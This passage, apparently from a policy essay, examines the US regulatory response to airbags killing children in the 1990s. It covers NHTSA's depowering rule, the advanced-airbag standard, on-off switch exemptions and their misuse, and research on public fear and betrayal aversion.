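Its co-founder, Robert Sanders, was a business lawyer in Baltimore. In October 1995 he was driving with his seven-year-old daughter Alison in the front passenger seat when he ran into the vehicle ahead. Multinational Monitor's *Destroy the Dummy, Destroy the Child* puts his speed at 9.3 mph. The airbag killed Alison. Her two brothers, who were in the back seat, were unhurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Father’s Grief Led to Proposed New Air Bags*.

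In July 1996 the coalition petitioned NHTSA for a blunt warning on every dashboard and a sticker for the owners of existing cars. In a fact sheet reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Parents' Group Petitions NHTSA for Stronger Airbag Warnings* (1996), the coalition argued that the industry had known of the danger for decades. General Motors had warned in 1969 that an airbag might kill a small child close to the dashboard. The 1974 study of a standing child, conducted by Volvo, used 24 piglets in place of small children, and the airbags killed eight and badly injured thirteen. NHTSA officials worried that a blunt warning would make people afraid of all airbags, but they largely gave way that November. The new labels warned that an airbag could kill or seriously injure children.

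These parents opposed the rule even though it was meant to save children. They objected that depowering would leave many children to die and would probably kill more adults, when other measures could save the children without those adult deaths. They wanted NHTSA to require on-off switches, which the next section covers, and a higher deployment threshold, so that airbags would deploy only in more severe crashes. They reasoned that an adult has little need of an airbag in a crash like the one that killed Alison Sanders, and that an airbag can't hurt a child if it doesn't deploy.

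The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also asked NHTSA to consider a higher threshold first. It pointed out that the standard had never banned depowered airbags, and argued that the carmakers were asking to be excused from the existing limits on injury. Consumers Union did not oppose depowering as a stopgap, but it too thought a higher threshold mattered more. It asked whether a few badly designed models had caused most of the deaths, in which case weakening every car's airbag would be a mistake. NHTSA replied that the deaths were spread across many makes and models.

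NHTSA replied that carmakers were already free to raise deployment thresholds. But depowering required a rule change, and it was the quickest fix for many vehicles. To require higher thresholds, NHTSA would have had to study the safety effects and the necessary lead time for every type of vehicle on the market.

This was accurate, but it did not fully answer the parents. Few carmakers had used that freedom, and NHTSA was relying on the same companies to choose the best remedy voluntarily while making one remedy easier. But a higher threshold would not have protected children in crashes just above it, and a rule requiring one would have come later. The best option was probably to allow depowering at once and start work on a mandatory threshold. NHTSA instead put off thresholds until its later rule on advanced airbags.

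### The dispute over the expiry date

NHTSA set the sled test to expire on September 1, 2001. The carmakers wanted no expiry date. They saw no reason to think the old level of force had been right, and they said it made little sense to redesign a model's airbag if they would soon have to redesign it again. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also thought a date was unnecessary, since NHTSA would be reviewing the whole standard anyway.

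Several safety groups and airbag suppliers made their support conditional on an expiry date. The Center for Auto Safety predicted that once carmakers had spent money on depowered airbags, they would be reluctant to pay for anything better, and the temporary test would become permanent. The suppliers said that airbags with two levels of force could be ready for 1999 models. They stood to profit from these airbags, but they also knew the technology. NHTSA agreed to set an expiry date, reasoning that a depowered airbag still inflated with the same force for everyone and that the existing standard already allowed better designs.

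Pressure to relax the standard further began almost at once. In October 1997 Senator Dirk Kempthorne was preparing a bill to remove unbelted dummies from the federal tests. Sanders, by then speaking for the group Parents for Safer Air Bags, called this a bad idea, according to The Auto Channel's *Parents' Group Blasts Auto Industry Over Air Bag Design* (1997).

Others petitioned NHTSA to keep the sled test permanently. NHTSA rejected the idea in its 1998 proposal, although most of the depowered cars it had tested could still pass the old barrier test. It pointed out that engineers had designed these cars years earlier to pass the barrier test. Nobody knew how much protection a car would offer if engineers designed it for the sled test from the start. Sanders similarly warned in Public Citizen's *Safety Advocates Urge Upgrade of Air Bag Test* (1998) that carmakers could not be relied on to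 test for crashes the law did not cover.

The sled test remained available until September 2006, five years longer than planned. The barrier test for unbelted dummies then returned for all new vehicles, but at a maximum of 25 mph instead of 30. As critics had predicted, the temporary relaxation was hard to reverse. They had also feared that it would keep better airbags off the market, but it did not, because in 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require them.

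### What happened to children

Carmakers switched to the sled test almost immediately. Kahane reports that vehicles certified with it made up about 70% of sales for the 1998 model year and about 99% by the start of the 1999 model year. Carmakers had depowered 84% of driver airbags and about 70% of passenger airbags in the models for which they supplied data. Some of the other passenger airbags got a different kind of inflator, and about a fifth did not change.

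Carmakers removed less force than NHTSA had expected. Across the models with data, the peak pressure of passenger airbags fell by an average of 13%, and the rate at which pressure rose fell by 18%. Even in the models that carmakers depowered, peak pressure fell by 18%, just short of the forecast 20–35%.

Kahane then compared the number of children killed by airbags in slow and moderate crashes with the number of vehicles on the road, measured in vehicle-years (one vehicle registered for one year). In the table, "redesigned" vehicles are those the carmaker had certified with the sled test, so they include some whose airbags had not changed.

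| Years of the crashes | Passenger airbags | Children killed by the airbag | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | First-generation | 65 | 886.7 |
| 1998–2003 | First-generation | 75 | 353.0 |
| 1998–2003 | Redesigned | 15 | 61.6 |

The first two rows cover the same generation of airbags, so the 60% fall between them must be mostly due to what people did differently. Parents were moving children to the back seat. In data from Florida, Maryland and Utah, the share of child passengers aged 3 or under riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001. Among children aged 8 to 12, it fell only from 39% to 35%. Airbag deaths in the older vehicles also fell most among infants, though they fell by about half among children aged 6 to 10. Some children who stayed in front were probably sitting further back or wearing a belt.

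The last two rows cover the same years, when all parents were hearing the same warnings. The death rate was 83% lower in the redesigned vehicles, and Kahane attributes this to the airbags. Some of the difference could still be due to behaviour. The blunter warning labels became compulsory in new vehicles in February 1997, so every redesigned vehicle had one and most of the older ones did not. People who buy newer cars may also be more careful about where their children sit. But these differences seem unlikely to explain most of an 83% gap. In an earlier analysis that Kahane cites, NHTSA attributed about two-thirds of the total improvement to the redesign and one-third to behaviour.

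Airbags are only one danger to a child in the front seat, so Kahane also looked at all deaths in frontal crashes. For front-seat children aged 12 and under, the risk of death was 45% lower with redesigned airbags (plausible range 30% to 56%). This fits the other result well, since airbags had caused about 42% of these children's deaths in first-generation vehicles, and preventing 83% of those would cut the total by about 35%. The reduction in risk was close to 60% for children up to age 5 and only 8% for those aged 11 and 12, whom airbags had seldom killed.

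NHTSA had forecast a 44% reduction in airbag deaths among children aged 1 to 12. The actual reduction was about 80%, even though carmakers had reduced airbag force less than expected. NHTSA had not counted on any benefit for infants, but between 1998 and 2003 first-generation airbags killed 11 infants in rear-facing seats and redesigned airbags killed none. Lower force alone therefore probably doesn't explain the success. Kahane suggests that other changes helped, such as inflators that use stored gas. Carmakers had also spent the 1990s redesigning passenger airbags to stay farther from the passenger.

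### What happened to adults

The data did not show the feared loss of adult lives. Kahane found that drivers' risk of dying in a frontal crash was the same with redesigned airbags as with first-generation ones, with a plausible range from a 5% reduction to a 4% increase. For passengers aged 13 and over, the risk was 5% lower, with a plausible range from a 13% reduction to a 5% increase. The rate of deaths caused by the airbags themselves was also lower with redesigned airbags, by 70% among drivers and 42% among adult passengers, though the figure for drivers is based on only 4 deaths in redesigned vehicles.

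These results can't show whether NHTSA's forecast for drivers was wrong. NHTSA had predicted that driver deaths would rise by less than 3%, which is well within Kahane's range. Thousands of drivers die in frontal crashes every year, so a 1% increase would mean dozens more deaths, but this kind of study would not detect it. Kahane's best estimates were a 5% increase for unbelted drivers and a 5% reduction for belted drivers, but either could easily be due to chance.

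The evidence is more reassuring for unbelted passengers, the group most at risk from the change. NHTSA had forecast a possible increase of up to 15.6%. Kahane estimated a 7% reduction, which was not statistically significant but makes the worst forecasts look unlikely.

The good result was partly due to carmakers' caution. NHTSA concluded in 2000 that they had typically kept enough force to pass the old 30 mph barrier test with an average-sized male dummy, and by about the same margin as before. This casts some doubt on the original case for the sled test, since many airbags could evidently become gentler without failing the barrier test. NHTSA's defence was that proving this for every model, with real crashes, would have taken too long. Nobody has tested the trade-off NHTSA said it would accept, because carmakers never depowered their airbags as far as the sled test allowed.

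Other researchers mostly reached similar conclusions. In a 2005 study that Kahane summarises, Braver, Kyrychenko and Ferguson compared vehicles from the 1997 to 1999 model years in crashes between 2000 and 2002. Drivers' death rates in frontal crashes were 6% lower with redesigned airbags, a difference that could be due to chance, but in pickup trucks the death rate was significantly higher. Kahane thought the pickup result needed more data and a closer check on which trucks had the redesigned airbags.

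An expert panel on redesigned airbags also heard mixed results in 2003. University of Michigan investigators found the newer vehicles at least as protective as the older ones, while preliminary data from a Florida trauma centre showed an 8% higher death rate with the newer airbags. A trauma centre's patients come from an unusual selection of crashes, so its figure should be given less weight than the national data.

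Later work has not entirely ruled out that the redesigned airbags harmed unbelted drivers. Some of these drivers may have faced a somewhat higher risk of death in 1998 and 1999 models, and there is some evidence of more serious chest injuries, the type NHTSA's engineers expected from a softer bag. Any harm was probably small and fell on people who did not wear seat belts.

### The advanced-airbag rule

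In 1998 Congress told NHTSA to improve protection for people of all sizes, with or without seat belts, while minimising the danger from airbags. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2000. It required carmakers to start installing advanced airbags in September 2003 and have them in every new vehicle by September 2006.

The new rule required carmakers to show that their airbags were safe for the people at risk. For the passenger seat, a carmaker could use a weight sensor or similar device to turn the airbag off for a small child. NHTSA would check that the device detected dummies representing children aged one, three and six. Alternatively, the carmaker could make the airbag inflate gently enough not to injure a child, which testers would check by placing a child dummy against the dashboard and firing the bag. They would do the same on the driver's side with a dummy the size of a small woman against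 the steering wheel. NHTSA also accepted systems that tracked a person's movement and switched off the airbag if they came too close, but no production vehicle had one by August 2006.

NHTSA estimated that these technologies, if they worked perfectly, could have prevented 95% of the known airbag deaths in slow crashes. Turning the airbag off for children up to about six would apparently not make them less safe, because there was no evidence that airbags benefited them. The rule left a gap for children aged 7 to 12, because NHTSA had no suitable crash-test dummy for those ages.

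The main dispute was again about people without seat belts. Everyone now accepted a return to a barrier test, but carmakers, airbag suppliers and the insurers' institute wanted to test unbelted dummies at no more than 25 mph. Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety, Consumers Union and Parents for Safer Air Bags wanted a top speed of 30 mph. A crash at 30 mph involves 44% more energy than one at 25. NHTSA estimated that 248 to 413 more people could die each year if carmakers did only the minimum needed to pass at 25 mph.

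The parents' group was therefore arguing for the test that the carmakers blamed for the dangerous airbags. Its position was still consistent, because the groups on its side believed that advanced technology could protect unbelted adults at high speed without endangering children, and that carmakers would use it fully only if the law forced them to.

NHTSA first leaned towards a temporary 25 mph, returning to 30 mph from the 2008 model year, but then decided to set 25 mph for the time being and leave the later speed open. It worried mainly about airbags with two levels of force, which use the gentler level in slow crashes and for people sitting close. To protect a small, unbelted woman at 30 mph with her seat fully forward, the gentler level would have to inflate the bag fairly fast, which might make it too forceful for a child leaning on the dashboard. NHTSA concluded that the uncertainty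 was "best resolved at this point in favor of minimizing risk" to the people airbags had endangered most.

The 25 mph requirement was less risky than the estimate of up to 413 deaths suggests. NHTSA had seen carmakers exceed the requirements of the sled test by a wide margin, and it expected them to do the same with the new test, partly because weaker airbags would save them very little money. It also raised the speed of the test with belted dummies to 35 mph, phased in from 2007, and promised yearly reports on how far vehicles exceeded the 25 mph requirement. In 1997, NHTSA had accepted a possible loss of adult lives with much less evidence about how carmakers would respond.

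According to the National Academies, airbag deaths of children became virtually nonexistent in vehicle models after 2002. The advanced-airbag rule can't account for the whole decline, because the rate was already close to zero in models built before the rule took effect. Automatic switching also introduced a new kind of error. In some early systems, a seat cover could turn off the airbag for an adult passenger.

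## Switches and exemptions for people at special risk

Gentler airbags helped only people who bought new vehicles. Tens of millions of vehicles already had first-generation airbags, so in November 1997 NHTSA issued a rule that let people at special risk have an airbag fitted with a key-operated on-off switch.

The rule was an exception to the federal ban on disabling safety equipment. The ban covered dealers and repair shops but not owners, so owners could legally disconnect their airbags at home. NHTSA worried that frightened owners would try this and hurt themselves, or would sell the car to someone who didn't know the airbag was disconnected.

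### How an owner got a switch

The owner first had to read a brochure that explained how airbags work, whom they had killed and how to avoid the danger without a switch. The owner then certified on a form that they had read it and that they, or someone else who used the car, belonged to a risk group. A false statement could be a federal crime. NHTSA checked the form and sent back a letter of authorisation, which the owner took to a dealer or repair shop. The installer had to report the work to NHTSA within seven days. Once turned off, the airbag stayed off until someone turned it on again with the key, and a warning light showed that it was off.

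There were four risk groups:

- infants in rear-facing seats who had to ride in front
- drivers or passengers whose doctor had advised that a medical condition made the airbag more dangerous to them than a crash without it
- children aged 1 to 12 who had to ride in front
- drivers who could not keep 10 inches between their breastbone and the airbag cover.

NHTSA thought people in the first two groups would definitely be safer with the airbag off, while those in the other two might be. It arrived at 10 inches by adding 2 to 3 inches for the zone where the bag hits hardest, 5 inches for how far a person may move forward while it inflates, and 2 to 3 inches as a safety margin.

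Anyone outside these groups would be less safe with the airbag off, even wearing a seat belt. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had run 40 mph crash tests with a belted dummy the size of an average man, and found that without an airbag the driver would have suffered life-threatening head and neck injuries. Turning off the airbag was riskier still in about 22% of 1997 models, which had belts designed to give way slightly in a severe crash on the assumption that an airbag would catch the person.

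### Why NHTSA dropped its first proposal

In January 1997 NHTSA had proposed a much simpler rule, under which a dealer could permanently disconnect an airbag for any owner who had read a brochure, with no reason required. The agency preferred switches, but carmakers had told it that they would need at least a year to develop them. A few months later several carmakers said they could supply switches in two to six months, so there was no longer a good reason to settle for disconnection. NHTSA objected that disconnection meant "off for one, off for all". Disconnecting a passenger airbag to protect a toddler would also leave the child's grandfather, or the car's next owner, without its protection.

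Deciding who should be eligible was harder. Members of the public sent about 600 of the 700 comments on the proposal, and nearly all wanted the choice left to the owner. The insurers' institute agreed, partly because it expected a backlash against any limit. Most of the companies and organisations that commented wanted NHTSA to keep deciding case by case. General Motors argued that the people most likely to disconnect their airbags were careful people who already wore seat belts and were seldom hurt by airbags.

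That argument also applies to switches and any other exemption that people have to request. Most of the older children airbags had killed were riding unrestrained. Parents who let a four-year-old stand at the dashboard would probably not read a government brochure and mail a form to Washington to request a switch.

The strictest procedure NHTSA considered would have made owners prove that they belonged to a risk group. NHTSA asked whether a large family would have to send in every child's birth certificate, whether a parent driving children to soccer would need affidavits from the other parents, and whether a short driver would have to submit a photograph of herself holding a ruler. While gathering this proof, owners would have been driving with an airbag that endangered them or looking for a mechanic willing to break the law.

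The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested the loosest procedure, which was to let owners ask a dealer for a switch. NHTSA rejected this and its own January proposal because the law allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with safety, and far more people wanted to turn off their airbags than would benefit (a later section covers the surveys). Under the final rule, which followed a suggestion by General Motors, NHTSA would take owners at their word, but they had to submit a form to the agency. NHTSA reserved the right to investigate, but it relied mainly on the form to make people stop and think.

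NHTSA admitted that the switches could still cause more deaths than they prevented if enough people used them wrongly. It accepted this risk because the public might otherwise turn against airbags altogether, the same reason it had given for depowering them.

### Telling real risk from worry

While working on the rule, NHTSA was answering letters from people who wanted an airbag disconnected. It received 11,838 in the 13 months to the end of October 1997. More than 60% concerned short adults, and most of the rest concerned adults with medical conditions. NHTSA granted about 4,200 of the roughly 4,700 requests that were not about height. About 85% of these were for adults' medical conditions, and NHTSA relied almost entirely on what the applicants' own doctors said.

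In July 1997, at NHTSA's request, George Washington University brought together representatives of 17 medical specialty organisations to decide which medical conditions justified turning off an airbag. They reviewed each condition using published research and their own clinical experience. They concluded that a condition justified switching one off only if it stopped the person from sitting far enough from the airbag.

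The panel advised against disconnecting airbags for most of the conditions people had cited. Pacemakers are built to withstand impacts, and an airbag spreads its force across the chest, so hitting the steering wheel could be worse. People with asthma or emphysema were in no danger of suffocating, because the bag deflates within seconds. The panel also advised against disconnection for people who were pregnant, wore glasses or were simply old. It gave the same advice for people with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, although it had little data on how they fare in crashes.

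Most of the exceptions were for people who can't keep enough distance from the airbag. Some people with a severely curved spine can't sit back from the wheel, and neither can some people with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism that shortens the arms and legs. Some passengers with Down syndrome have an unstable neck and can't reliably stay upright in the seat. The panel also made an exception for the few infants the driver has to watch because of an illness.

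The panel could not name a height below which a driver should turn the airbag off. It noted that airbags had inflated in front of short people an estimated 150,000 times and that 14 of those people were known to have died, or about one in 11,000. The insurers' institute had asked 13 women between 4 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 2 inches tall to try sitting 10 inches from the airbag in a dozen vehicles. Ten managed it in every vehicle, and the other three in nearly all. In another survey, only 5% of women said they normally sat closer than 10 inches, and NHTSA noted that drivers often underestimate the distance.

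Probably few of the people who wrote to NHTSA were lying. Someone with a pacemaker could easily have proved it, so a rule requiring documents would not have excluded that person. The mistake was to assume that the condition made an airbag dangerous. Applicants' doctors often made the same mistake, because a cardiologist is not an expert on airbags. Knowing how airbags injure people made it possible to replace a long list of diagnoses with one measurement that a driver could make at home with a ruler.

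The panel's advice was better supported by reasoning about how airbags injure people than by data. Apart from the drivers who had blacked out at the wheel, NHTSA knew of no airbag death in which an existing medical condition had made the person more vulnerable. But it had not searched systematically for adult deaths, and a modest extra risk to people with a rare disease would not have shown up in a few dozen cases. If a doctor still supported disconnection for a condition the panel had rejected as grounds for it, NHTSA granted the request and sent the panel's report to both doctor and patient.

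### Few people fitted a switch

Far fewer people obtained switches than the surveys had suggested. Morgan (2003) reports in *Results of the Survey on the Use of Passenger Air Bag On-Off Switches*, written for NHTSA, that the agency had authorised 91,482 switches by August 2002 but knew of only 12,513 installations, about one in seven.

Some installers may not have sent in their reports. Permission also didn't guarantee a switch. NHTSA could not force carmakers to supply switches or dealers to install them, and dealers could insist that owners sign away the right to sue. Ford had estimated the cost at $124 before profit, while other manufacturers had mentioned $300 to $400. Some owners probably read the brochure and moved the child to the back seat, which was what NHTSA most wanted.

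It is hard to say whether 12,513 was too few, because nobody knew how many people needed a switch. The number may have been low because the rule screened out people who were worried but not in danger, or because it discouraged people who were in danger.

### What pickup drivers did with theirs

In 1995 NHTSA began letting carmakers build a passenger airbag switch into vehicles that had no back seat or one too small for a rear-facing infant seat. Parents whose pickup truck had no back seat could not follow the advice to put a child there. By July 2001, according to Morgan, 11.7 million pickups with factory switches were on the road. Their owners had not needed to fill in a form or claim to be at risk.

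In 1997 NHTSA said it had no sign of a misuse problem with factory switches, which were then in 1.3 million vehicles. Surveyors later checked how people used them by talking to drivers in stopped trucks and looking at the switch, because its setting isn't visible from outside. They did this 3,182 times between July and November 2000, in California, Georgia, Michigan and Texas. The sample was not nationally representative, but the states were spread across the country and had many newer trucks.

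The table shows how often Morgan found the airbag switched on. The figures for children cover trucks with only children in the front passenger seats, and the others cover trucks with only teenagers or adults there.

| Age of front passenger | Airbag on | Recommended setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27% | Off |
| 3–4 | 24% | Off |
| 5–6 | 26% | Off |
| 7–8 | 41% | Off |
| 9–10 | 53% | Off |
| 11–12 | 70% | Off |
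| 13–15 | 78% | On |
| 16–19 | 83% | On |
| 20–59 | 85% | On |
| 60–69 | 81% | On |
| 70 and over | 44% | On |

Drivers had left the airbag on in 48% of the trucks where only children aged 1 to 12 were riding in front. They made this mistake most often with the oldest children, whom airbags seldom killed, so the danger was smaller than the figure suggests. Still, about a quarter of children aged 1 to 6 were sitting in front of a live airbag. For infants, the airbag was off 86% of the time. In the other four cases, two drivers were using someone else's truck and two thought they had turned the airbag off.

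Although 98% of drivers knew they had a switch, many didn't know which children should have the airbag off. Some thought a three-year-old was safe in front of an active airbag, while others turned it off for teenagers over six feet tall. NHTSA was partly to blame, because its only brochure on switches was for people deciding whether to get one and did not plainly tell truck owners to turn the airbag off for every child up to 12.

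When the passenger seats held only teenagers or adults, 17% of drivers had the airbag off. Some feared for an elderly passenger, apparently because they had heard that airbags endangered older drivers who sat close to the wheel. Others simply disliked airbags. Another 15% of those who had it off said they sometimes or often carried children, and some drivers left it off permanently rather than risk forgetting to switch it off. In trucks with a bench seat, a child sometimes sat in the middle with an adult by the door, and one airbag covered both, so neither switch setting was right for both passengers.

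Morgan estimated that by December 2001, 17 teenage and adult passengers had died because these switches were wrongly set. The airbags in the same trucks had saved 81. Over the full life of the trucks, the deaths would reach 68 if drivers kept behaving the same way. NHTSA had no estimate of how many children the switches had saved, so nobody could say whether the switches had done more good than harm.

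A rough calculation from Kahane's figures suggests that the number of children was also small. Between 1998 and 2003, redesigned airbags killed about 62 children per billion vehicle-years. At that rate, they would kill fewer than one child a year in 11.7 million trucks without switches. At the rate for first-generation airbags over the same period, the number would be about four. The real numbers would be higher, because children in pickups ride in front more often, but the switches could only save children if drivers used them. In trucks with redesigned airbags, the switches quite possibly caused more deaths than they prevented. In the 1990s, NHTSA had estimated that factory switches would do more good than harm only if the rate of misuse stayed below 7%.

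### A hard exemption or an easy one

NHTSA had feared this result, and it was one reason the agency refused to allow factory switches in all new cars. A driver who already has a switch can act on a passing worry at no cost. Someone who has to read a brochure, sign a declaration and pay a few hundred dollars usually won't. But the same obstacles stand in the way of a driver who really can't sit 10 inches from the wheel, and they are hardest to overcome for people with little money or poor English. (AI companies that vet users before lifting a restriction face a similar choice, which a later section covers.)

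The pickup survey did not include the vehicles of people who had applied for a switch, so it doesn't show that they used it more carefully. They may well have forgotten to reset it just as often. The application process limited the damage mainly by keeping the number of switches low. Pickups had more than 900 factory switches for every retrofitted switch that NHTSA knew of, so the same rate of misuse with retrofitted switches would have put far fewer people at risk.

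An inherent weakness of both schemes was that someone had to remember the switch on every trip, because the right setting depends on who is in the seat. Morgan called the switches a "fairly successful interim measure" but concluded that self-adjusting airbags had to replace them.

### The proposal to narrow the exemption

NHTSA always meant the switches to be temporary. The 1997 rule set no end date, but the agency later limited it to vehicles built before September 2012, then moved the limit to September 2015, as Digital Dealer's *NHTSA Finalizes Air Bag On-Off Switch Rule* (2012) reported. After that date, NHTSA kept approving switches for newer vehicles by choosing not to enforce the ban. By then it received few requests, an average of 58 a year from 2015 to 2017.

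In September 2024 NHTSA proposed making the exemption permanent but narrower (Federal Register, 2024). Drivers who can't sit far enough back and people with certain medical conditions would still qualify. Children aged 1 to 12 would no longer qualify in vehicles with advanced airbags. Infants would qualify only in the minority of those vehicles that inflate the bag gently in front of a rear-facing seat, because there was less experience with that design than with systems that turn the airbag off. Police and other emergency vehicles would get their own procedure because they carry equipment that an airbag could throw at occupants.

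NHTSA's main evidence was that it had not confirmed any child's death from an airbag in a vehicle certified to the advanced standard. It acknowledged that much of the improvement probably came from parents putting children in the back seat. The record is still reassuring, though less so for children aged 7 to 12, whom the official tests leave out. NHTSA said it could still make exceptions, such as for a child whom a car's sensors failed to recognise.

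The Federal Register notice estimated the economic benefit of the change at no more than about $19,000 a year, roughly half from avoided costs and half from greater safety. The safety half assumed that a switch makes no difference to a child in a car with advanced airbags, and that drivers would wrongly turn the airbag off for 10.3% of older passengers. If the first assumption is wrong, the benefit could easily disappear. The stronger argument for the change is that an automatic system doesn't rely on the driver remembering to set it, and that even a switch that protects nobody can leave an adult without an airbag.

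NHTSA does not appear to have issued a final rule. In December 2025 the government's docket still listed the plan as NHTSA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The agency has also been trying to renew the application form, which expired in February 2020. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) assumed 150 requests a year and attributed a recent decline to the pandemic and the expired form. However, the average had already fallen to 58 before the pandemic began or the form expired. When NHTSA moved to submit the form for approval in 2026, it reported that nobody had commented on the 2025 notice.

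## How people react when a safety device kills

By 1997 many American car owners were afraid of their airbags. In the year starting in late October 1996, more than 27,000 people called NHTSA's hotline about them, and about half were interested in having one disconnected. Letters asking for permission to disconnect an airbag rose and fell with the news. About 400 a week arrived in April and May 1997, possibly because of heavy coverage of public hearings on airbags in March. By mid-September the rate had fallen to just over 100 a week. It nearly doubled in October, after reporters learned that the agency had sent a draft rule on airbag switches to the White House budget office.

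### More people wanted airbags off than were in danger

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety commissioned a telephone survey in January 1997 and surveyed vehicle owners that August. The August interviewers asked owners whether they wanted an on-off switch for their airbags, then asked again after describing the cost of a switch, the benefits of airbags and the ways to avoid the danger without a switch.

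| Survey | Wanted a switch for the driver's airbag | Wanted a switch for the passenger's airbag |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 30% | 67% |
| August 1997, before the information | 27% | 26% |
| August 1997, after the information | 12% | 16% |

Few of these people needed a switch for themselves, since nearly all drivers could sit far enough from the airbag. The need for a passenger switch is harder to judge, because a parent might want one for a child. But among 137 people in the August survey who had passenger airbags and carried children in front, only about 20% gave a reason for doing so such as a full back seat. More than half of the others said they or the child preferred having the child in front.

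Interest in a passenger airbag switch fell by 41 percentage points between January and August, even though the number of vehicles with passenger airbags was growing by about a million a month. NHTSA attributed the drop to news coverage, because a child's death had been reported shortly before the January survey and no similar story had appeared just before the August one. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people. Either way, a poll taken just after a widely reported death does not reliably predict what people will want six months later.

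NHTSA took the fall in the number of people who wanted a switch during the August survey as proof that even a few facts calm people down. That is probably right, but the interviewers had also mentioned the price, and people who decided against a switch because of the price may have been as frightened as before. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

NHTSA thought news reports had persuaded parents to move children to the back seat, but had also led people to think only about the airbag and forget the steering wheel they would hit without it. The agency cited research on how people judge risk, including a 1980 study in which members of the public ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Researchers attributed such differences partly to control, because people accept much larger risks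 when they choose them, as smokers and mountain climbers do. If lack of control explains the fear of airbags, it should help to tell owners how to avoid the danger, not only how small it is.

The surveys also suggest that NHTSA was reasonable to fear a backlash against airbags when it allowed carmakers to depower them. By the rough calculation in the section on that decision, even the worst forecast was acceptable if depowering stopped owners from disconnecting about one airbag in eight. In January 1997, 13% of people said they would like the driver's airbag permanently disconnected, and 19% said so about the passenger's.

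The small number of switches that owners later obtained is weak evidence that it was exaggerated, because the rule excluded people outside the risk groups and nobody counted the airbags that owners disconnected at home. Nobody can know either how many owners would have acted if NHTSA had left the airbags as they were and more children had died.

### What frightened owners wanted to know

In June 1997 NHTSA held nine focus groups of about ten people each in Illinois, Maryland and Florida. Three groups consisted of parents of young children, three of short adults and three of older adults. All the participants had heard that airbags could kill children, but many did not know that the advice to sit in the back applied up to age 12, or that the danger to drivers came mainly from sitting too close to the airbag. Some complained, before seeing the agency's material, that the media had used scare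 tactics.

Three of the groups compared a short folding leaflet with a long brochure and unanimously preferred the brochure. They wanted enough balanced detail to make up their own minds. For instance, they asked why the advice on children used an age limit rather than a height or weight limit.

Some of the details relieved fears that a short leaflet might not have addressed. Between 30% and 40% of participants were surprised to learn that an airbag deflates within seconds. They had imagined it would stay inflated and smother them or trap them in the car. Participants also liked having a specific distance to aim for, and many said they would try to sit 10 inches back.

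Only about 30 people compared the two brochures, and they had come to a meeting to talk about airbags. Many organisations that commented on NHTSA's proposal thought an earlier brochure was too long and technical, which may be true for people reading at home. Still, the participants' reactions suggest that frightened people don't necessarily want reassurance. The participants wanted to know how airbags work and whether they were in danger themselves.

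### Choosing the more dangerous airbag

Ignorance explains part of the fear in 1997, but it can't explain the results of an experiment in which people knew the exact odds, published by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in 2003. As Sunstein (2005) describes it in *Moral heuristics*, participants chose between two equally expensive cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself.

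Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die in the first car and 101 in the second, including one killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds of the participants chose the first car. When Koehler and Gershoff offered a 2% risk or a 1.01% risk, with no mention of an airbag that kills, people chose the lower one. They had understood the numbers, and most were still willing to nearly double their risk of death to avoid being killed by the airbag. Koehler and Gershoff did similar experiments with vaccines and smoke alarms.

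Koehler and Gershoff attributed the choice to betrayal aversion, people's extra reluctance to risk harm from something they trust to protect them. In the experiment, the better airbag saved 100 people for each one it killed, which is close to the ratio of about 95 to one in NHTSA's totals for real airbags up to 2009.

The comparison with plain numbers leaves some doubt about whether betrayal caused the reaction, because it removed a vivid description of a death along with the betrayal. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015), participants read about an airbag coming out with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived. An equally vivid death unrelated to a safety device, such as one caused by a fuel tank fire, might have put some of them off too.

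The choice was also hypothetical, and every driver in the experiment faced the same small risk from the airbag and could do nothing about it. A real driver, however, could measure the distance to the steering wheel and find that the danger hardly applied. This may be one reason far fewer than two-thirds of Americans tried to get rid of their airbags.

### What weakens the reaction

*Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) used five studies to test whether emotion drives the choice. Time reported groups of 120 to 246 people, and ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* reported that most participants again avoided the safer airbag. This supports the original result, although it comes from the same two researchers.

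More people chose the safer product when its safety device caused harm by failing to act rather than by acting. Pleasant images and a visual display of the risks also made people more willing to choose it. People were less averse to the safer product when choosing for someone else. The aversion was strongest among those who scored high on a test of intuitive thinking, which suggests that people who reason more deliberately are less prone to it.

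The visual display is the most useful of these for a company or regulator, because it helps people see how small one chance in 10,000 is. This somewhat supports NHTSA's plan to use graphics and video in its campaign. Pleasant images are more doubtful, because they would presumably make people more comfortable with a dangerous product as well as a safe one.

The finding about choosing for others applies to engineers and regulators, who always do this. They probably feel less of this aversion than the people who will sit in front of the airbag. They may therefore see more easily that the second car is safer, but they are also likely to underestimate how strongly its owners will object to it.

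### Whether the reaction is a mistake

Sunstein thinks the participants who chose the first car made an error. He argues that people rely on simple moral rules that usually work well, including one to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. The rule makes sense for a babysitter who neglects a child or a guard who robs the shop, because a betrayal by a person does damage beyond the immediate loss; the family, for example, may never feel comfortable with a babysitter again. But an airbag is a product, and Sunstein says people should choose it "if and only if it decreases aggregate risks".

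Koehler and Gershoff disagreed in a reply that the journal printed with Sunstein's article. They argued that a death caused by a safety device does harm beyond the death itself, because the victim's family may lose trust in carmakers and safety agencies and feel more vulnerable in general. In one of their earlier studies, people's distress about an exploding airbag was linked to a sense that social order had broken down. They accepted that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal whatever the sacrifice, but thought some sacrifice could be reasonable.

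Sunstein replied that the wider damage falls mostly on other people, so the argument works only if participants were altruistic enough to double their own risk of death for strangers' peace of mind. He also found the defence circular, because the distress meant to justify betrayal aversion is itself a result of that aversion.

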